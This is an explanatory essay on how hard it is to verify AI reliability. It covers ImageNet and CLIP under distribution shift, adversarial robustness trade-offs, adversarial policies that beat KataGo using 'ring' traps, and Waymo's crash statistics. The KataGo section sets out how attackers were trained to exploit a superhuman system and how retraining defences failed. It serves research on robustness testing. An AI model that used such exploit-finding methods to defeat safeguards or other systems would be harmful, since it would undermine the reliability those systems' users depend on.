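ImageNet, the best-known collection of labelled photographs, has a standard task with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test for it by repeating the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, paid online workers to pick those that fitted each class, and kept 10,000.

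Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a famous early network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The 95% confidence interval for the best model's accuracy on the original test was 82.5% to 83.2%. That range was valid only for pictures from exactly the same source, and the new pictures effectively came from a different source, even though the original procedure had been carefully copied.

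Overfitting does not seem to explain the lower scores on the new pictures, even though researchers had tuned their models on the same test for years. If it did, the newest models should have gained less on the new pictures than on the old ones. The ranking hardly changed, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one.

The choice of pictures mattered more. For each candidate picture, Recht and colleagues recorded the share of workers who selected it as an example of its class. On a set of the most popular candidates, with an average share of 93%, models scored 2 points higher than on the original test. On the set that best matched the original, with an average share of 73%, they scored 12 points lower. Both sets contained only correctly labelled pictures, so the 14-point difference in accuracy came from a detail of the selection process.

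Many ImageNet classes have no exact definition, so these votes are also the closest thing the dataset has to a specification. On average, only 71% of workers selected an original test picture as belonging to its labeled class. MYCIN's evaluators had similar trouble agreeing on prescriptions.

The researchers also rebuilt the test for CIFAR-10, a narrower task with tiny pictures in ten classes. Whether the narrower task was safer depends on the measure. The best model there lost only about 3 points of accuracy, falling from 98.4% to 95.5%, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%, while that of the best ImageNet model rose by about 60%.

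### Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

A model that does well on new pictures may simply be a better model. To separate the two, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define a model's effective robustness as

*ρ*(*f*) = acc<sub>shifted</sub>(*f*) − *β*(acc<sub>original</sub>(*f*))

where *β* is the accuracy on the shifted test that standard models with the same original score typically achieve. On the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet, a model with 80% on the old test should get 1.11 × 80 − 20.2 = 68.6% on the new one. If it gets 72%, its effective robustness is 3.4 points.

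Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 settings. Some settings used artificial changes, such as noise, blur or adversarial examples, and others used unmodified photographs from new sources. Robustness to the artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to the new photographs. Adversarial training did help with neighbouring video frames, which differ only slightly. On one set of videos, it gave an average effective robustness (accuracy beyond what a model's standard test accuracy predicts) of 6.7 points, but among ResNet-50 networks, a common design, it lowered accuracy on those frames by 8.5 points. A proof that a model withstands small changes is therefore weak evidence that it will be reliable in ordinary use.

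Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped on several kinds of new photographs, though the gains were modest in 2020. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, while another trained on 300 million pictures had a slightly negative one.

### CLIP on the same tests

A year later, OpenAI released CLIP, a model with much broader training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes training it on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. For each picture, CLIP had to work out which of 32,768 snippets of text belonged to it, according to *CLIP*, OpenAI's summary for general readers. To use CLIP as a classifier, a person supplies the names of the classes, and CLIP finds the description, such as "a photo of a dog",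 that best matches the picture. Researchers call this zero-shot use because CLIP needs no labelled examples of the task.

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard network trained on ImageNet, because both had the same accuracy on the original ImageNet test.

| Test set | Contents | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original test photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
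| ImageNetV2 | New photographs from Recht and colleagues | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet Sketch | Black-and-white drawings | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, embroidery, toys and so on | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet | Objects in odd positions or from odd angles | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The comparison in the last row is biased against ResNet-101, because the pictures were chosen for being misclassified by a closely related model. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) notes that ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A use only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which may help explain how CLIP could score higher on them than on ImageNet itself. On the new photographs and the sketches, which cover all 1,000 classes, ResNet-101 lost 12 and 51 points respectively, and CLIP lost 6 and 16.

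This is strong evidence against the failure claim. The two systems did the same task equally well under familiar conditions, and CLIP, the broader one, failed much less often when conditions changed. But CLIP was also trained on about 300 times as many pictures and differed from ResNet-101 in design, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of its advantage came from breadth.

### Making CLIP narrower

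Another experiment by the team held most of those differences constant. The researchers kept CLIP's learned features and fitted a simple classifier on top of them, using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4% on ImageNet and by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2. It fell by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, 3.8 on ObjectNet, 2.8 on the sketches and 1.9 on ImageNet-A. Average accuracy over all seven shifted tests fell slightly.

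OpenAI compares a model tuned in this way to a student who revises only from past exam papers, which is a little harsh, since the tuned model still got about 84% on ImageNet-R, far more than ResNet-101. Its effective robustness almost vanished mainly because its higher ImageNet score raised the accuracy one would expect on other datasets. Specialising improved the model on ImageNet and lowered its accuracy on other datasets by a few points, which is a sensible trade-off for a company whose pictures will always look like ImageNet's.

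Engineers may be able to reduce that drawback. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) reports tuning CLIP on ImageNet with an added penalty that favours simpler models. This improved accuracy on ImageNet and on all five shifted sets in the table.

### Why broad training helped

Unlike ordinary classifiers, CLIP learns from captions, so captions were an obvious possible explanation for its robustness. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, trained CLIP-style models and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures. The two kinds were about equally robust, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP, which suggests that the training data explains the difference. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) disputes the view that captions contribute little.

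Another worry was that CLIP's training data included the test pictures. Radford and colleagues searched for duplicates and found that they rarely changed a test score by more than 0.1 points. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed any training picture that resembled a test picture more closely than ImageNet's own training pictures did, then retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on the shifted tests fell only a little.

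That procedure still left millions of other drawings and paintings in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) estimated that drawings, paintings and similar pictures made up at least 7.9% of a web collection of 200 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone, it did noticeably worse on drawings and paintings. They concluded that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of coping with unfamiliar kinds of picture. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) also identifies varied training data as a prerequisite for success on new kinds of picture.

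*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares four CLIP models with different training data. Moderate image distortions fooled the weakest model 25.8% of the time and the strongest 13.2%. The paper concludes that careful selection of the data matters more than its quantity.

On this evidence, CLIP's advantage came largely from having fewer unfamiliar inputs. This does little to defend the failure claim, because CLIP still classifies more sketches correctly, whatever the reason. It does support the verification claim, because a tester can't know whether a test is really unfamiliar to a broad model without knowing what is in its training data, and nobody can look through 400 million pictures.

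*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) is a test designed to be new even to models trained on web pictures. Older tests used blur, noise and compression, which are common online. *LAION-C* uses six much stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of unrelated pictures. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The models were much less accurate on average than on the older distortions, and their accuracy varied far more, but the best models matched or outperformed the best people. Models can therefore perform well on unfamiliar distortions, though this comparison does not show whether broader training is the reason.

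Today's general models still lose accuracy when a task changes. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, such as counting points and completing jigsaws, each in a standard and a shifted version. GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 92.6% on the standard versions to 80.6% on the shifted ones, Gemini 4 Argon's from 87.6% to 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5's from 71.3% to 48.7%. None of the three was trained specifically for the puzzles, so part of the drop may be only because the shifted versions are harder.

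### Where CLIP failed

CLIP read printed text well but correctly identified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic beginners' dataset on which people score 99.75%. A very simple classifier that works directly on the pixels did better. Radford and colleagues found almost no similar images in CLIP's training data. They conceded that CLIP does little to fix the underlying brittleness of neural networks and relies on the hope that its training data will cover everything.

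CLIP was also only slightly better than guessing at counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car in a photograph, and it was poor at telling apart car models, aircraft variants or flower species. Specialised models made these fine distinctions better, so the failure claim holds for some tasks. A tester could not have predicted which ones from CLIP's ImageNet score.

CLIP's mistakes also depend on the user's wording. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the possible labels for photographs of faces included offensive ones such as "criminal" and "animal". CLIP assigned offensive labels to about 32% of people aged 20 or under. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to about 9%. Unlike a conventional classifier, which has one fixed list of labels to test, CLIP becomes a slightly different classifier with every new list. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) says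 that researchers have yet to test such models rigorously on naturally difficult pictures, especially across different uses.

### Does resistance to small changes cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argue that a classifier may have to give up some ordinary accuracy to resist adversarial changes. They prove it for an artificial task in which the label is either +1 or −1. One strong clue, itself +1 or −1, matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak clues, say 10,000, each a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 when the label is +1, or −0.03 when it is −1.

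A single weak clue is nearly useless, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01. That average is centered on 0.03, three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, so a classifier that uses its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every clue by up to 0.06 can't disguise the strong clue, but can shift the average of the weak ones from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

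No cleverer classifier can escape the problem. Suppose one is right on 99% of the unaltered inputs with each label. Among inputs labelled −1, 5% have a misleading strong clue of +1, and the classifier can get at most a fifth of these wrong. But an attacker can make an input labelled +1, with a correct strong clue, look exactly like them by lowering its weak clues. The classifier will answer +1 for at most a fifth of these altered inputs, and they make up 95% of those labelled +1. Its accuracy under attack is therefore limited to about 19%. In general, if *δ* is now the error rate on unaltered inputs and *p* is how often the strong clue is right, accuracy under attack is at most

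*p*/(1 − *p*) × *δ*

The proof assumes that no classifier for the task can be both very accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that people may be both when classifying real pictures. They suggest that networks could still lose accuracy in practice if their high scores rely on fragile clues.

Early measurements fitted the theory. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compares 18 ImageNet models and finds that smaller changes to an image were enough to fool the more accurate ones. Its explanation is that a network needs to be sensitive to fine detail to tell similar breeds of dog apart, and an attacker can exploit that sensitivity.

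Later results show that the loss of accuracy from adversarial training varies widely. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same design, but the gaps ranged from 20.5 points to a slight advantage for the robust network. The average accuracy of new robust ImageNet models on unaltered pictures rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. The most robust of them was 78.8% accurate on unaltered pictures and 62.1% accurate under attack.

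Training an image classifier to resist weak attacks can make it more robust without reducing its accuracy on ordinary pictures. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) reports results for the same network designs trained against increasingly large changes to images, using a 100-class version of ImageNet. Without adversarial training, a ResNet-50 got 79.0% of ordinary pictures right and 45.9% under a weak attack. Training against that attack raised accuracy under attack to 73.6%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures was 79.3%. With training against changes 12 times as large, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell to 69.9%.

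This last series shows the trade-off between generality and reliability on a small scale, since accuracy eventually falls as the network has to be right on a wider set of inputs. CLIP's training also widened the range of inputs, but it added millions of new examples. Adversarial training mostly reuses the same pictures and trains the network to ignore details that would have helped it tell them apart.

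## Go programs and their unexpected defeats

Winning at the board game Go is precisely defined, whereas image classifiers are hard to check partly because nobody can define a correct label exactly. The rules of Go fit on a page, a simple program can work out who has won a finished game, and the best Go programs have been far stronger than people for years. Go programs are therefore a good test of whether a narrow task and a precise specification are enough to make a system reliable.

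### The game and the program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests language models on Go concepts, defines a group as stones of one colour connected along the lines, and its liberties as the empty points next to it. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. At the end, players score points for the parts of the board they control, White gets a few extra for moving second, and the player with more points wins.

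KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

In July 2026 KataGo played three games against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. Shin had five hours a game, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move. Shin also got a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (*韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*, 2026). He lost the first game heavily and won the other two (강, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, 2026).

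### Training an opponent to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker started from random play and learned only from its own moves, since the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the weights. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, and moved on to a stronger version or one with more search whenever it was winning often enough.

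The first attacker exploited a technicality by leaving stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without removing them, which ended the game before those areas counted. Human players would normally have agreed that the stones were lost, but KataGo had trained on the stricter scoring rules used in these games. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost every test game. They then trained a new attacker against the patched version, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo. The new attacker beat KataGo both with and without the patch.

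| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. More search helped, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits. Given a billion visits at the last position in each game where it could still have won, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

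The attacker is bad at Go. It ranked as a novice on a public server, and a team member who was a novice beat it. So beginners beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. A rating system that gives each player a single number for strength cannot represent these results.

### The ring

The attacker begins by making a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could save the ring with moves that a beginner might find, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

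David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network works out a group's liberties by passing information along its stones, and cannot tell when the information has come back to where it started. If the group forms a ring, the network would then count the same liberties several times and judge the group very safe. Wang and colleagues found that swapping a stone or two to break a ring drastically changed many KataGo versions' evaluations, although the swap hardly affected the real state of the game. This confirms that the ring shape causes the error, but it doesn't confirm Wu's explanation of why.

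People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest bot available on the server, which was based on KataGo. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. Shin, a much stronger player, had needed a head start of two stones to beat KataGo in ordinary play. The two faced different versions of KataGo, but the contrast gives some idea of the gap between its average and worst-case strength.

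Other Go programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and people have used rings to beat both programs and several others. Checking KataGo's moves against another program's would therefore be a poor safeguard, for the same reason that majority voting worked less well than expected in the experiment with 27 versions of one program.

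### Three attempts at a defence

Wu responded in December 2022 by starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions with rings. Five months later, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new version when it used search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo that had much more of this training, as well as two defences of their own. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.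 They then trained new attackers against each defence.

| Defence | New attacker's method | KataGo's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 version | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
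| | Ring, by the ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

These defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4% of its games when KataGo had 4,096 visits. But most of the attackers took much less computing to train than the programs they beat. Against the first two defences, they took between 5% and 26% as much. The transformer was an exception because its own training had been short.

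The "gift" attack exposed a different fault. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then needs to recapture one, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

Repeated training protected KataGo well against attacks already used against it, but finding new attacks was difficult. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program, if researchers can find ways to generate the attacks with less computing.

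The transformer's failure rules out one popular explanation, that convolutional networks fail because they process the board in small pieces. In a position with a ring on an 11 by 11 board, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits, although Black was winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%. The transformer also became more vulnerable to the original attacker as further training made it stronger.

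Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play contributed to the fault. A program that plays only copies of itself may rarely explore strange positions, and may settle on a way of judging groups that fails when the groups form rings. If so, KataGo's narrow training hurt it much as a lack of drawings in the training data hurt ordinary image classifiers.

Later work has made some progress. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, which cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70.4% to 23.9%. However, they measured this on 24 existing games and did not train a new attacker, the test that the earlier defences failed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on another remedy suggested by Tseng and colleagues, training against a varied population of opponents. This made programs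 harder to exploit in a different two-player game, but a newly trained opponent still learned to beat each of them more than half the time.

The notes for KataGo's May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, mention experimental support for training transformers but no fix for the program's weakness with rings. This is only weak evidence that the weakness remains, since the project publishes its networks separately.

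### Why nobody found the weakness earlier

Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, and the version of KataGo that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 2.9 billion samples. KataGo therefore has to judge almost every position by its resemblance to others. Smaller boards have far fewer positions, and the attacks did not work on the smallest ones. The original attacker won with rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12, and the most successful later attackers needed at least 11 by 11. The attackers had trained mostly on large boards, so one trained specifically on small boards might do better there. Still, the pattern fits the argument that a larger set of inputs is harder to cover, even when the task and the rules stay the same.

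KataGo's average strength made the problem hard to notice. If rings decide one ordinary game in 100,000, a tester who watches 10,000 games will probably see no such defeat, but an opponent who knows the trick can produce a ring in nearly every game. KataGo's failure rate therefore depends on its opponent. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did.

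Because Go has an exact rule for winning, the researchers could recognise and count thousands of defeats automatically, without the disagreements that MYCIN's evaluators faced. The rule also helped them find the weakness by giving the attacker a clear result to learn from after every game, which a chatbot's attacker often lacks.

But the rule applies only to finished games. To find a misjudged position in advance, a tester has to know who should win from there, and that cannot be read directly from the rules. *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (2026) studies a generalised version of Go, with boards of any size and a compressed record of earlier positions. It proves that deciding who should win is complete for exponential space, which roughly means that the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The theorem does not apply directly to a 19 by 19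 board, but it illustrates how hard a game with short rules can be.

Programs can solve some local fights exactly. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 problems in which programs proved whether a group could survive. The programs search less by identifying a zone of the board outside which moves don't affect the result. A ring attack is harder to isolate this way because the ring can extend across much of the board and the trap may take a hundred moves to build.

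KataGo's developers had already fixed several weaknesses by hand. For example, they wrote special code for ladders, long zigzag chases that beginners learn early but neural networks often misjudge. Developers can make such repairs only after somebody notices the problem.

These experiments don't support the failure claim, since KataGo is a narrow system and nobody compared it with a broader one. They do show that a system can be very hard to verify even when it has one task and a perfect rule for success. Tseng and colleagues expect open-ended tasks to be harder still. That seems likely for verification, though a system with more varied training might avoid some of KataGo's mistakes.

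### When rare failures matter

Rings almost never arise in normal play, as Wang and colleagues agree. The weakness therefore matters little to a player who uses KataGo to review games. The positions come from ordinary play, where the program is extremely strong, and a rare piece of bad advice does little harm.

The reply is much weaker when somebody can gain from a failure. A fraudster can keep varying a payment until one gets past a bank's fraud detector, then reuse the method. Discovering the attacks on KataGo took a great deal of computing, but afterwards Pelrine needed only the game records to learn them. A bank could make this harder by updating its detector as the attacks change, which Tseng and colleagues suggest as a possible defence for Go programs.

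Making failures rare is also not enough when a single one would be a disaster, even if nobody is trying to cause it. A catastrophic fault that occurs once in a million flight hours is a thousand times more frequent than the US aviation regulator's target allows.

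## Driverless cars and the limits on where they drive

The rules of Go cover everything that can happen on the board, but nobody can list in advance everything a driver may meet. A mattress may fall off a lorry, or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. Most companies that build driverless cars therefore limit where and when the cars drive.

### The operational design domain

Companies set these limits in the car's operational design domain, which can cover places, weather, times of day and types of road, according to BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023). A company might begin with the mapped streets of one suburb, in dry weather, at up to 45 miles an hour. It can leave out snow and freeways while it collects evidence about the suburb, and add them later.

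A Level 4 car needs no supervision within such limits, while a Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere. No Level 5 car exists yet, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study summary from a research institute that US insurers fund.

A car with limits on where it can drive also has to notice when it is about to break them. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* asks developers to show that the car drives safely within its domain, detects when the conditions no longer hold, and then hands over to a person or reaches a safe state. If they can't show this, they may have to narrow the domain. Detection can be hard because conditions can change gradually, as when fog thickens. The limits also do little to control what happens within them, since a child can run into the road on a dry suburban street.

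California has written this approach into law. The DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the state's 2026 rules, requires a manufacturer to name the domain and certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside it. For an ordinary car, the manufacturer must also complete at least 50,000 test miles throughout the domain before commercial use. To change the permit's operating limits later, it needs another 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough.

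By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without an injury crash support only the conclusion that the rate is below about 60 per million miles. That limit is about 16 times the rate for human drivers where Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, operates. The mileage requirement may catch a car that is clearly unready, but nearly all the assurance that a car is safe has to come from the safety case.

### How many miles without a death

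In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves by driving alone. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse, its cars would have to drive

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

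Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take far more driving, 8.8 billion miles, because researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, and if they were 5% safer, it would need 215 billion. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so by Kalra and Paddock's calculation the cars would need only 3.9 million injury-free miles to match the human rate of reported injuries.

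Fleets have since grown far beyond a hundred cars. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them in the last three months. This is close to the 275 million in the calculation, but it doesn't settle whether Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is a national average that includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's published comparison covers city streets. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes in the areas where it operates, and it does not report them as a separate category.

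The company also points to a simulation of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it took the place of the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it took the place of the other driver. This is useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal kinds that only a driverless car would cause.

### What a software update does to old miles

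The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that tests can support a reliability claim only if they used the same version of the software. For parts that rely on machine learning, it says evidence from earlier versions is probably unusable, because nobody can explain well enough what has changed.

If each update reset the mile count to zero, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have to run one version for almost 16 months to reach 275 million miles. No company could wait that long to repair a known fault. Counting miles from earlier versions in full is also wrong, because an update that fixes one fault may introduce another.

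*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) works out a compromise for the simpler case in which the software stays the same but the season changes. In its example, if an assessor is 90% sure that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are worth about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds very little, because it doesn't reduce the assessor's doubt about the comparison. A move from dry weather to snow would be harder to justify, since few assessors would be 90% sure that snow is no worse.

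Evidence about a driverless car's safety can be specific to narrow conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that can overrule a car's planned movement. Its worked example uses 50,000 of the monitor's decisions, all from one software version at junctions with traffic lights, in dry daylight and within a single band of speeds. Even then, a safe outcome after the monitor brakes does not show that braking was necessary. Assessors have to simulate what would have happened without braking, so their judgement depends on the simulation.

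Waymo's published record combines miles from all its software versions. Waymo says that dividing the miles by version would leave too few for firm conclusions, that researchers commonly pool versions of other safety technology, and that it assesses each release separately before use. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent versions strongly affect the result. But the result is still an average, and the version on the road today could be somewhat better or worse.

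### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo compares its number of crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from its published rates and percentages. The intervals use the same kind of statistical model as Waymo's but treat the human rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
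|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

With only three serious crashes, one more would noticeably change the percentage, but even the low end of the interval is a large improvement. Waymo's cars also had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers, and 9 that injured cyclists, compared with 65 expected.

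Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected for human drivers, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Waymo's car is seldom the one behind. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS research paper, found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and that other drivers ran into the back of them 40% less often. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its totals do not show how often one of its cars braked in a way that surprised the driver behind.

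### How fair is the comparison?

The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same counties. Waymo restricts them to passenger vehicles on the kinds of streets it uses and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles per mile. An average police-reported crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed cars with human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate look nearly twice as high relative to the human rate.

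People also fail to report many crashes, whereas driverless car companies have to report even minor ones to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash figure for human drivers, assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

One objection is that the average human driver is too low a standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Insurance claims data partly address the objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent-model cars, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

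Robotaxis sometimes drive empty, with nobody inside to injure, which probably accounts for some of the reduction in injuries. However, crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. It is harder to adjust for the greater danger of driving late at night, because Waymo has no hourly figures for human mileage.

The independent check by IIHS is valuable because Waymo did not count its own crashes. IIHS researchers read reports of 736 public-road crashes by self-driving cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer than the roughly 200 expected of human drivers over the same distance. A few doubtful judgements could not have reversed that result. IIHS still relied on mileage that Waymo had volunteered.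 No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates.

### From one city to five

Waymo's public driverless service began in Phoenix in 2020, according to IIHS. It expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. The company's June 2026 safety update was the first to include Atlanta. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

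| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |

Waymo's crash rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. Its reduction looks larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%) mainly because the human rate in San Francisco is so high. IIHS used a broader measure, police-reportable crashes, and got a different ranking. On that measure, Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, but that figure comes from a small sample from the first year of service. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistency in what counts as reportable may explain the San Francisco figure.

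The newest areas still have too few crashes for firm conclusions. Atlanta's rate of 0.81 is based on about seven injury crashes, and the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3 to 1.7. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes there, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the same distance, and a fleet no safer than them would have none about 15% of the time.

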